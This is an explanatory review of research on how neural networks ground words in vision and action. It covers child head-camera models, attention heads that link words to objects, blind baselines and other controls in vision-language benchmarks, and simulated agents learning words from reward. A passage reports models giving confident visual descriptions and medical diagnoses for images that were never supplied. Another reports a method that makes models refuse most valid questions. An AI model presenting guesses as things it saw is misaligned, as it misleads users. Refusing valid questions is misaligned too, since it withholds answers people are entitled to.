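The test frames in the 2024 study came from the same set of videos as the training data, so the network might have learned particular scenes rather than the categories. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, checked this by transcribing the rest of the child's recordings with speech-recognition software and training a model only on those. It scored 57.1% on the original test, against 56.9% for a model trained on automatic transcripts of the original videos, so familiar footage explains little of the result. Training on both sets, about three and a half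 times as much data as in the 2024 study, raised accuracy only to 63.2%.

The researchers then trained separate models on each of the three children in SAYCam and tested them on 41 categories, using frames from videos the models had not seen. The best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. These models also beat chance on the other children's frames, but by a smaller margin. Replacing the word-averaging text encoder with a small Transformer, the attention-based type of network used in most language models, made no consistent difference.

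Vong and Lake think the number of well-matched examples explains the differences between children. By the CLIP threshold that Tan and colleagues used, the first child's data had 9,320 such pairs, the second's had 3,514 and the third's had 3,223. The accuracies follow the same order, but data from three children is weak evidence for the claim. On the white-background photographs, the second child's model scored lower than the third's, at 28% and 30%.

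In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that networks and children learn under such different conditions that the networks' success is weak evidence about whether children need innate knowledge of language. He notes, for example, that children exposed only to a degraded language create a well-structured one, which networks seem unable to do, and that people struggle with artificial languages that networks learn easily. These examples are mostly about grammar, so they don't undercut the finding that word-object links can form from co-occurrence, but they do count against treating CVCL as a model of a child.

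The objection about learning conditions is easier to test. CVCL could go through its data up to 400 times in shuffled order, whereas a child lives through each day once. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained BabyCL on the same child's recordings in a single pass, in chronological order. BabyCL stores some of the earlier data and mixes it into later training steps. It also learns from unlabelled video by grouping frames from the same three-minute stretch.

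BabyCL scored 43.4% on the original four-picture test. A simpler model trained in a single pass scored 27.5%, hardly better than guessing, and one trained on shuffled data with hundreds of passes scored 57.3%. A model can therefore learn some words without repeated shuffled passes, but it may need a large memory. BabyCL's video store can hold up to 60% of the stream. When Jiang and colleagues cut it to 12%, the model's best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, one point above a simpler model that also replayed old material.

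None of these models learned much about how words combine. Jiang and colleagues also asked their models to choose between phrases such as "wash cup" and "fill cup" for a given frame. BabyCL chose correctly 61.0% of the time and the model trained with hundreds of passes 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One noun, two unrelated tokens

CVCL's training directly rewards matching pictures with utterances. Most VLMs train mainly by predicting the next word, which puts less pressure on them to use the picture. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether prediction alone can link a word to a scene, and which parts of the network implement that link.

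Wu and colleagues' main experiment uses text from CHILDES rather than pictures. CHILDES is an archive of transcribed conversations with children in which the transcribers also noted what was happening, for example that the child ran to the toy box. The researchers gave every word two separate tokens, one for notes about the scene and one for speech. The scene token and the spoken token for "book" have unrelated index numbers, so at the start of training they have no more in common than "book" and "horse". The networks started from random weights and learned only to predict the next token, so any connection between the two tokens has to come from how they are used.

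In the test, a network might receive a scene note that the child asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this". The test measures the probability the network assigns to "book" as the next spoken token. The mismatched version is the same except that the note mentions a toy instead of a book.

Wu and colleagues used 100 nouns from a standard inventory of children's early words, choosing ones that occurred at least 100 times in both forms. A language model wrote ten contexts for each noun, and people checked them. The networks never saw these contexts in training. For each noun, the other 99 were each used as the mismatched scene word.

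### Measuring the link

The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to a word. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and less likely words have higher values. The grounding information gain of a noun v is the amount by which the right scene token lowers the surprisal of the spoken word:

G(v) = (1/N) Σₙ (1/M) Σᵤ [ s(v | cₙ, u) − s(v | cₙ, v) ]

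Here s(v | cₙ, u) is the surprisal of the spoken word v in context n when the scene token is u. There are N = 10 contexts and M = 99 mismatched nouns. G is zero if the scene token makes no difference.

Take "book" with just two contexts and two mismatched nouns, "toy" and "box", and suppose the network gives the spoken word these probabilities:

| Context | After scene "book" | After scene "toy" | After scene "box" |
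|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With natural logarithms, the surprisals in the first context are 1.61, 3.91 and 4.61. The two mismatched values average 4.26, so the gain is 4.26 − 1.61 = 2.65. In the second context, the gain is 3.00 − 1.90 = 1.10. The two gains average about 1.9, so the matching scene makes the spoken word between six and seven times as likely.

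### Which networks form the link

Wu and colleagues trained Transformers with 4, 12 and 18 layers. They also trained Mamba-2, a recent design, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dates from 1997. Both of these networks read text in order and carry a running summary forward. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random starting points.

In the Transformers and Mamba-2, surprisal after a matching scene token kept falling during training, while surprisal after a mismatched one levelled off early at a high value. The LSTM's two curves stayed close together. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM compressing everything it has read into one state, so it can't look up an earlier token by its content. Since Mamba-2 formed the link, a Transformer's form of attention doesn't seem to be necessary. The LSTM result supports a narrower conclusion, because they tested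 only a four-layer version that read in one direction.

A network could get a positive gain by learning which tokens tend to appear near each other. To test how much of the gain this explains, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token stretches of training text contained both tokens of each noun. At successive points in training, they measured how well the logarithm of this count predicted the noun's gain. In the Transformers and Mamba-2, the relationship strengthened early and then weakened while the gain kept growing. In the LSTM, the relationship strengthened, but there was very little gain.

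So raw counts don't fully explain how strong a link becomes. This doesn't mean the link comes from something other than co-occurrence, since the network learned only from the scene notes and the speech around them. Finer patterns in that text, such as the order in which the two tokens appear, could still matter.

### The heads that carry the link

Each Transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. To find which heads mattered, Wu and colleagues calculated how much each attention weight influenced the prediction. In a 12-layer Transformer, the scene token's influence on the spoken word was weak early in training, then rose sharply and was strongest in layers 7 to 9.

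They called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its influence ran from the scene token to the position just before the spoken word. In the example, such a head carries information from the scene token "book" to "this", the last word before the predicted one. They also looked for gather heads, which collect information from earlier tokens into the scene token and are mostly in layers 3 and 4.

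A head that looks influential may still be unnecessary, so the researchers set the aggregate heads' outputs to zero and measured surprisal again. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

| Training steps | Aggregate heads per test case | Surprisal, network intact | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
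| 10,000 | 5.1 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.7 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

After 20,000 steps, switching off about seven aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, this cuts the probability of the right word by more than half. Switching off random heads had no effect, nor did switching off gather heads. Wu and colleagues suggest that gather heads contributed little here because the test contexts were so simple.

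This is better evidence than an attention map because removing the heads changed the prediction. But zeroing a head removes everything it carries. The experiment shows that these heads are necessary for predicting "book" well, but not that replacing what they carry with the information for "toy" would make the network predict "toy".

### From scene tokens to pictures

The main experiment is limited because its scene tokens are symbols too. The network learned to connect one arbitrary token with another, which is not grounding in Harnad's sense. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be read as a study of "symbol binding", the way a network ties symbols to each other, and they present it as a stand-in for grounding.

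They therefore repeated it with images from Visual Dialog, a collection of question-and-answer conversations about photographs. Wu and colleagues encoded the images with DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, rather than CLIP, whose image vectors already reflect language because its encoder learned from captions. They fed DINOv2's patch vectors straight into a new 12-layer Transformer, so any link between words and pictures had to form there.

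The network received a photograph and a question such as "what is it?", and the test measured the surprisal of the object's name. For the mismatched version, an image generator repainted the part of the photograph containing the object. The background stayed the same, so the network couldn't do better by guessing from the rest of the room, although a badly repainted patch might itself have affected the prediction. Surprisal was again lower with the matching photograph, but the gap was somewhat smaller than in the text experiment. An intermediate version that used written captions instead of photographs gave a larger gap than the photographs did.

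The image version also had aggregate heads. Wu and colleagues counted heads in which at least 70% of the influence from the image came from patches inside the box around the object, and found about 34 after 300,000 training steps. Switching them off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off the same number of random heads raised it to 8.11. About a third of the increase would therefore have come from losing any 34 heads. The number of aggregate heads explained at most a quarter of the variation in how well the network had linked different words to their objects.

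These small networks link words to objects, but weakly. A surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200 for the right name, so a network like this would rarely name the object in the photograph. The test is also easier than the request for the mug next to the kettle, because with a single object the network never has to choose between candidates.

It is less certain whether large VLMs work the same way. Wu and colleagues found many heads with the aggregate pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely used VLM, but they did not systematically switch them off, which would take a lot of computation because of the number of visual tokens. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, so some of the link between words and pictures exists before the language model processes the image.

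## Testing whether a model uses the image

Wu and colleagues repainted the object in a photograph to check whether the network's next word depended on how the object looked. Most tests of VLMs don't change the picture. They give the model one picture and one question, then mark its answer right or wrong. A model that always answers "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" will usually be right, and its score will look the same as that of a model that used the picture.

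Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, measured how strongly the text alone pushes a model towards an answer. In one of their examples, the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach" and the photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. They first give the model only the caption and record its preferred word, here "volleyball". The strength of this linguistic prior is

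p = P(preferred word) ÷ [P(preferred word) + P(right word)]

with both probabilities taken from the text-only run. If "volleyball" gets 0.60 and "soccer" 0.05, p is 0.92. In all five of the small open models they tested, a higher p went with fewer correct completions once the model had the photograph as well.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sources of such guesses. One is general knowledge from pretraining. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator it has never seen because refrigerators come in standard sizes. The other is patterns in the test's own answers. In VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos of rooms, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether a book or another object is closer, and the book is the right answer to 60 of them.

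### The blind baseline

A blind baseline is a model's score without the images. Researchers can use it to divide the full score into the part expected from random guessing, the part the text adds and the part the images add. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with and without the images on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions about pictures. Each question has five options, so random guessing scores 20% on average.

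| Model | Without images | With images | Points the text adds to chance | Points the images add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 17.9 | 39.9 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro look equally good in the usual ranking, but GPT-5.1 gains more from the images. Gemini 3 Pro gains about twice as much as either.

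Asadi and colleagues summarize such results by dividing the score without images by the score with them. Four leading models averaged 70–80% on this measure over six tests. This ratio overstates how well the models do without images, because it counts correct guesses. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 50% by guessing without images and 70% with them would have a ratio of 71%, even though it got nothing useful from the text. GPT-5.1's ratio on MedXpertQA-MM is 67%, but the text accounts for only about half of its score above chance.

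Subtracting a model's score without the picture from its score with it cannot show which individual answers came from the picture. A model that answers "yellow" both with and without the photograph may still have used the photograph when it was available. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels answers by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and therefore treats the label only as a behavioural proxy for whether the model used the image.

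A model's score without the image also depends on how researchers word the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three tests when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as though the image were attached. Refusals can also lower the score. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a college-level test, without the images, but they counted refusals as wrong, so a model that refused more often would have scored lower on the same questions.

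A test with a low blind score may also contain patterns that the model hasn't yet learned. To check for these, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, scored it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had covered every question. Its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench but hardly changed on MMMU, so GPT-4o's success on MMMU came mostly from general knowledge. They also tested MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that text-only models could answer. Before training, the blind score was 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

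Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading VLM they compared and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. Since the model never saw the images, its score doesn't show that it can read X-rays. Researchers run the same control on agents that explore buildings.

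### The same question about two pictures

Test designers can also build the control into the questions. In a balanced pair, they ask the same question about two similar pictures with different answers, such as a yellow banana and a green one. The second version of the Visual Question Answering dataset (VQA), from 2017, made this design standard. A model that ignores the pictures gives the same answer twice, so it never gets both right, and its accuracy on single questions cannot exceed 50%.

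Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, made the design harder by including pictures that contradict common sense. Each of their 300 pairs has an ordinary picture and an odd one, such as a hand with six fingers, a blue banana or a mouse hunting a cat. The odd picture was generated to match the ordinary one in every other respect. They asked each question in yes/no form and as multiple choice, with the common-sense answer among the four options.

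| Model | Yes/no, ordinary | Yes/no, odd | Four options, ordinary | Four options, odd | Share of errors on odd pictures that follow common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% | 81.7% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 94.0% | 75.9% | 95.6% | 74.4% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 63.7% | 94.7% | 58.9% | 73% |

The last column refers to the four-option questions. All three models use the pictures, since a model that always gave the ordinary answer would score zero on the unusual ones. But they lose up to 36 points when the picture is unusual, and most of their wrong answers are the common-sense option, which would get only a third of them if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Step-by-step reasoning helped: the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL got 36.2% of the unusual pictures right, averaged over both formats, and its reasoning variant got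 53.2%. Size helped less reliably, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning variant reached only 58.4%.

A model that succeeds on the ordinary picture and fails on the odd one may be unable to make out the odd detail, so the pairs can't establish Chen and colleagues' claim that it must be overriding what it sees. A model that can't count fingers, for example, will guess "five" both for an ordinary hand and for one with an unusual number of fingers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evidence that the model can make out the odd detail when nothing about the scene suggests an answer.

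### Changing which answers are common

Another early design, VQA-CP (short for "changing priors"), rearranged the VQA data in 2018 so that the most common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. If nearly all the training bananas are yellow and most of the test bananas are green, a model that has learned to say "yellow" will usually be wrong. The design penalizes models that rely on the answer frequencies in that training set. It doesn't work as intended for a model already trained on much of the web, because the designer no longer controls what the model learned beforehand. A developer who knows that the test reverses the frequencies can also exploit it by making the model favour rare answers.

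Designers can still make a test harder to guess by removing predictable questions. Brown and colleagues did this to VSI-Bench after training LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about video, on 10,000 questions from the same templates. Training raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so a developer who saw only the first number could mistake that gain for progress in spatial understanding. They then filtered out 2,768 of the 5,130 test questions as predictable. The trained model's score fell from 57.1 to 48.7 with the video and from 44.7 to 32.0 without it, so the gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. When they removed the same number of questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4.

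Filtering also changes the test's content. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the filtered questions as a separate test.

### Captions that differ in who does what

The test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is one of several caption tests for word order and roles. In one example, a model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". A blind baseline, which gets the captions without the image, can answer this example correctly because grass does not eat horses.

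*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether programs could choose the right caption without seeing the image. One program rated how plausible each caption was, another rated its grammar, and each chose the caption it scored higher. These programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 existing tasks. The wrong captions in those tasks came from rules that swapped or replaced words, which produced phrases such as "Empty zebras".

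CLIP's poor result still stands, because a model that scores near chance on a test with such giveaways has evidently not used them. But the giveaways weaken the later claims of improvement, including the gains that Yuksekgonul and colleagues got by training with swapped captions, since a model can learn from such training to reject odd sentences. Hsieh and colleagues retested methods of this kind on better captions and found that the older tests had greatly overstated the gains.

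The researchers had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were still sensible and grammatical, such as "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman" for a picture of a woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant. They checked by hand that each caption misdescribed its image. They then kept only a subset in which the plausibility and grammar programs scored the wrong caption higher as often as the right one, which left 7,512 cases.

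Two years later, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 such tests and found that models could still do well on SugarCrepe without the images. A CLIP model scored 72.9% on it, while a captioning model that they had trained on similar captions scored 82.4% without receiving any images at test time. A wrong caption that adds a detail to the right one is longer and therefore less probable as a whole, so a language model that picked the more probable caption was right 93.6% of the time when the added detail was an attribute. The filtering had worked only against the programs used to do it. Hsieh and colleagues' grammar program was near chance, at 52.7%, but two closely related programs scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and an unrelated language model scored 79.5%.

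Udandarao and colleagues recommend the scoring used in Winoground, a 2022 test that applies the idea of balanced pairs to captions. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions, often made of the same words in a different order. A model earns the group score only if it matches every image to its caption and every caption to its image. A text-only model prefers the same caption for both images, so it always gets one of them wrong. The score doesn't show why a model fails, since a model may handle the word order correctly but be unable to make out a detail in the picture.

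### Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers call it hallucination when a model describes something the image doesn't contain. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, counts the objects in a caption that are absent from the image. A model can score well on it by writing very short captions, which have less room for invented objects. POPE, from 2023, uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a kettle in the image?", with equal numbers of present and absent objects, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. POPE tests only whether an object is present, so a model can do well and still get the kettle's colour or position wrong.

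The balance between "yes" and "no" answers affects how a test's results can be interpreted. Fang and colleagues asked four models follow-up questions in cases where the photograph had failed to correct a wrong guess from the text. The models usually agreed that someone was playing soccer (64–93% right, depending on the model) and that the women were the ones playing (74–89%). They were right only 16–30% of the time on false suggestions such as "Are the women playing volleyball?", compared with 53–61% in cases where the photograph had corrected the guess. Fang and colleagues conclude that models perceive the right evidence but fail to exclude the misleading alternative. But the right answer was "yes" to the first two kinds of question and "no" to the third, so a tendency to agree would produce much the same pattern.

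Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit cite research that traces hallucination to reliance on language patterns, with the image having less influence as the answer gets longer. This fading influence is not always a fault. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's direct access to the image at different points in its answer. On synthetic tasks, cutting access before the model had written down the relevant attribute lowered accuracy, and replacing the stored image information shifted answers towards the replacement. Both changes had smaller effects after the model had written the attribute down. A model that has written "the mug is blue" can continue from its own words, but if those words are wrong, it continues from the mistake.

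A harder version of the absent-object test uses famous photographs that the model can recognize. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced public figures in such photographs, including John F. Kennedy, with synthetic faces and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Six models named the missing person at least half of the time, and the highest rate was 72.7%. A separate run asked only whether the photograph was authentic. GPT-5.6 detected 17.4% of the synthetic-face edits but 52.6% of the edits that inserted a different celebrity, which give the model a second identity to check.

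### Taking the picture away

In all the tests so far, the model has an image to consult. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 fields, from radiology to street scenes, and gave them to models without the pictures. They call it a mirage when a model describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

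The invented details were as specific as licence plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attack and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. If an upload fails, a user could receive such a diagnosis with no sign that anything went wrong.

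These results show that a fluent visual description is no evidence that the model saw anything. They don't show that the same model ignores a picture when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. Giving the model a wrong picture comes closer to testing that than giving it none. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a test in which a quarter of the pictures match the question and the rest are unrelated, blank or noise. Its mirage rate is the share of all cases in which the system accepts a picture it should reject. A system that accepts everything therefore scores 75%, and a score of 15% means that the system accepts one in five of the pictures it should reject.

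Asadi and colleagues also introduce B-Clean, a method that removes from an existing test every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 74–77% of the questions in each of three tests. GPT-5.1 trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly on the full MedXpertQA-MM test but led by 41.1% to 39.1% on the remaining questions.

Lucky guesses account for many of the questions B-Clean removes, though. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would discard them all. The questions that survive also tend to be worded in ways that lead models to a wrong answer. On what remained of MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the cleaned scores only to compare the chosen models, not to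 measure any model's visual ability.

### Scores by category in ERQA-Plus

Tests meant for robots often report a separate score for each skill. *ERQA-Plus* (Yang and Fernando, 2026) has 1,766 multiple-choice questions about 711 images, most of them from a robot's point of view, and sorts the questions into 12 categories such as spatial reasoning, intention and path planning. GPT-4o drafted the questions, Gemini 3 Pro graded them, and GPT-4o revised the weak ones. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, answered 83.4% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

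The large categories have enough questions for useful comparisons between models. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 80.7% on spatial reasoning, while Prismatic-7B, the VLM inside some well-known robot controllers, scored 53.8%. Comparisons in the small categories are less reliable. Yang and Fernando describe the performance of RoboBrain2.5-8B, a model trained for robotics, on the hardest categories as their most significant finding. It scored 73.3% on temporal reasoning, while the larger Qwen model scored 46.7%. All the scores in that category are multiples of one fifteenth, so it probably has 15 questions, and the difference would be 11 right answers against 7. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 48% to 89% for RoboBrain2.5-8B and about 25% to 70% for the Qwen model.

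Yang and Fernando report no blind baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 83.4% comes from the images. They tried to keep clues out of the questions' wording, but some remain. One question asks which object is probably for filtering water and offers two faucets, a handle and a sponge. A model can use common knowledge to rule out the handle and the sponge, which raises its chance of guessing correctly without the image from 25% to 50%. The automatic grader is only a partial safeguard, since its marks had a correlation of 0.42 with human graders' marks on a sample of 300 questions.

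A category label also records what the question's author meant to test, which may differ from what made the model fail. A single wrong answer can be more informative. One question asks which object is closest to the left side of a robot that faces the camera. The correct answer is the cup, but Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and RoboBrain2.5-8B all chose the can, which is on the viewer's left. They evidently found the objects but used the viewer's point of view instead of the robot's.

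### When prior knowledge becomes an error

Using prior knowledge is sensible more often than these tests suggest. People do it too, and in a dim or blurred photograph "yellow" is a good answer to a question about a banana. Suppose one hand in 1,000 has six fingers, and a model miscounts five as six, or six as five, in 1% of pictures. In 100,000 pictures it will count six fingers on 99 of the 100 unusual hands and on 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. When it counts six, the hand really has six only 9% of the time, so "five" is the better answer. On CDH-Bench, where half the pictures are odd, a count of six would be right 99% of the time. A model that answers "five" because nearly all hands have five fingers would therefore do well on ordinary photographs but lose marks on CDH-Bench.

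The reply fails when the model can see the detail well enough to outweigh its expectation. Bao and colleagues have the best evidence of this because they also showed each face on its own. Kimi-K3, a large open model, could tell the replacement face from the original in 55 of 119 cases. Yet in those 55 cases it judged 63.6% of the full photographs authentic. In another test, they took photographs with a wrong person added at the edge, cropped out the familiar composition, and gave the event and date in words. All 21 models that usually recognized the scenes and caught at least a tenth of the forgeries judged authenticity more accurately from the crop and the words than from the whole picture. GPT-5.6's accuracy, averaged over edited and untouched photographs, rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's barely rose.

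Suppressing prior knowledge would not fix this. Bao and colleagues also swapped one unknown bystander for another, a change that contradicts no fact a model could know, and the models identified it in at most 2% of cases. The prior knowledge that misled the models about Kennedy also lets them notice that a jet airliner is out of place in a picture from 1900.

When a model is given no image, it can reasonably guess from prior knowledge, but it should not present the guess as something it saw. Training can reduce this error, but it can also make the model refuse valid questions about real images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares methods by how often this happens. Prompting the model to classify each case itself cut these mirages to 1.3%, but the model then refused 72.6% of the valid questions. The paper's own training method gave a better trade-off, though the model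 still refused about 29% of them.

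## Learning words by acting in a simulated world

In a simulated room, an agent can be rewarded for picking up the object that an instruction names and penalized for picking up anything else. A VLM gets no such feedback from a photograph when it misnames an object in it. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind used simulations like this to find out how much language a network that started with no words could learn by acting.

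### Learning from reward

Hermann and colleagues built rooms that may also contain wrong objects matching part of the instruction, such as a plain pink ladder when the agent is told to find the pink striped one. The simulator picks the objects, their positions and the layout at random for each episode (one attempt at one instruction), so an agent that always went to the same corner would soon lose points.

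The agent's network has four modules, which train together:

- The vision module is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the current view (84 by 84 pixels) and outputs a grid of features.
- The language module turns the instruction into one vector. If word order matters, it is an LSTM that reads the words in sequence. Otherwise it adds up the word vectors, which made training faster.
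- The mixing module joins the two outputs into a single vector.
- The action module, a two-layer LSTM, combines that vector with a memory of earlier steps. It outputs a probability for each movement and an estimate of the reward still to come.

Training adjusts all four modules to maximize the expected return,

E[ Σₜ λᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and λ is a discount slightly below one. If λ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 60 steps counts as 0.55 at the start, and one that arrives after 200 steps counts as 0.13. The agent therefore gains by finding the object quickly.

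Suppose the instruction is "mug" and the room holds a mug and a kettle. An agent that chooses at random gets +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so its estimate of the reward should be 0. If it walks into the mug, the reward is higher than the estimate, and training raises the probability of the movements that led there, given that word and those views. If it walks into the kettle, training lowers the probability of those movements. A single episode doesn't show whether the reward depended on the mug's shape, colour or place in the room, but over many episodes only the shape stays the same.

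### Predicting the next view and the instruction

The agent learned nothing in millions of episodes when trained on reward alone. The task was about as simple as the simulator allowed, with one room, two objects and a one-word instruction from a vocabulary of 59. Hermann and colleagues attributed the failure to sparse rewards. The agent gets at most one reward per episode, after up to 300 steps, and learning from reward makes no use of the views it receives along the way.

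They therefore gave the network auxiliary predictions, extra training tasks that use the same modules. One task was to predict the next image from the current image and the chosen movement. A left turn, for example, should shift everything in view to the right. Another was to predict the instruction from the current view alone. Two more reused stored experience to predict rewards and to improve the estimate of future reward. The agent trained on all four tasks learned fastest.

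Predicting the instruction resembles the cross-situational learning that Vong and colleagues tested with a child's head-camera recordings, because the named object is always in the room while the other object changes. The agent may therefore learn some of what words mean from co-occurrence and learn from the reward to act on that knowledge. The agent's own movements also determine what it sees, an advantage over the network trained on recordings.

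Agents can sometimes learn words from reward alone, however. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues trained a similar agent on 56 single words in a room with two objects, and it learned to walk straight to the right one without any auxiliary prediction. Its episodes ended after 100 steps instead of 300, and its language module handled only one word at a time. These differences might explain why this agent learned and the other did not, but neither study isolated the cause.

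An auxiliary task sped up learning in the follow-up study. The network took the last four views of a stored episode and the instruction, and predicted whether the reward had been positive, negative or zero. In effect, this trains the network to judge whether a word matches a view.

### Known words make new ones easier

In both studies, the agents learned slowly at first and then much faster. Hermann and colleagues measured how quickly three agents learned the same 20 shape words, including "jug", "spoon" and "zebra". One agent started from nothing, another already knew "ball" and "tv", and the third already knew 20 other shapes. The agent that knew two words learned notably faster than the untrained one, and the agent that knew 20 learned faster still.

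Much of the early delay has little to do with language. An untrained agent has to learn to tell objects from walls and to move towards what it is looking at. But the agent that knew two words already had these skills, so they don't readily explain why knowing 20 words helped more. Hill and colleagues found the same advantage and compared the sudden acceleration with the vocabulary spurt that psychologists describe in young children. They also showed that an agent that mastered two words, then five, then ten and eventually all 40 shapes learned the full set sooner than one trained on all 40 from the start.

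The agent in the 2017 rooms needed a staged curriculum to learn harder instructions. To learn to fetch an object from a room with a floor of a given colour, it needed four lessons of increasing difficulty, and it solved each one only after mastering the previous one. A set of tasks that included "pick the red object next to the green object" also required a curriculum. An agent that started in two rooms joined by a corridor did not learn these tasks, but one that had first learned them in a single room eventually did. Several red objects could be present with only one beside something green, so the agent had to learn to choose an object by its relation to another, as the request for the mug next to the kettle also requires. It could do this only within a handful of fixed sentence patterns and six colours.

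### Combinations the agent had never met

An agent that has stored each instruction as a separate command will fail on a new combination of familiar words. To test this, Hermann and colleagues withheld some pairings of colour and shape, such as "red mug", from training. Both objects in the test rooms came from the withheld pairings, so the agent couldn't find the target by ruling out a familiar one. It understood the new phrases, even when it had trained only on two-word phrases and never on a colour or a shape alone, which means that it had worked out what each word contributed. The agent trained only on two-word phrases needed fewer episodes than the one that also trained on single words, perhaps because a two-word instruction carries more information.

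Comparison words transferred less evenly. After learning "larger" and "smaller" from objects such as balls and guitars, the agent applied them almost perfectly to mugs and ladders. After learning "lighter" and "darker" on seven colours, it did significantly better than chance on four new ones but made mistakes. The researchers suggest that it is hard to infer what people mean by "lighter" from the red, green and blue pixel values of a few colours.

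These results come from the best five of 16 runs with different training settings, so they show what the method can achieve but not how often it works. Hermann and colleagues also didn't train the agent on two-dimensional versions of the same tasks, as later experiments did, so the results don't show that the 3D viewpoint was responsible for the agent's success.

### Colour or shape

Children tend to assume that a new word for an unfamiliar object refers to the object's shape, not its colour, size or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias, and Hill and colleagues adapted the classic experiment on it for their agent. During training, the made-up word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and nothing else in the simulation was black or a pencil, so "dax" could mean "black", "pencil" or both. In the test, the agent had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

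An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words mostly chose the black fork, which matched in colour. An agent that had learned eight of each also preferred the colour match. Only an agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words showed a clear shape bias. The researchers think a balanced vocabulary favours colour because the pixel values contain colour directly, while a network has to compute shape. They suggest that the human bias may come as much from how often children hear shape words as from how their perception works. The third agent learned both more shape words and fewer colour words than the second, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

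A robot taught the word "mug" with a single blue mug may come to use the word for blue things, and the words it already knows affect how likely this is.

Hill and colleagues also measured which parts of the network each kind of word relied on. Colour and shade words relied mainly on early layers of the vision module, and shape words more on later ones. Vision contributed less of the network's activity for "left" and "right" than for other words, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these words are grounded in action. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they did not switch off any part of the network to test whether the behaviour depended on this activity.

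### Learning a name from one exposure

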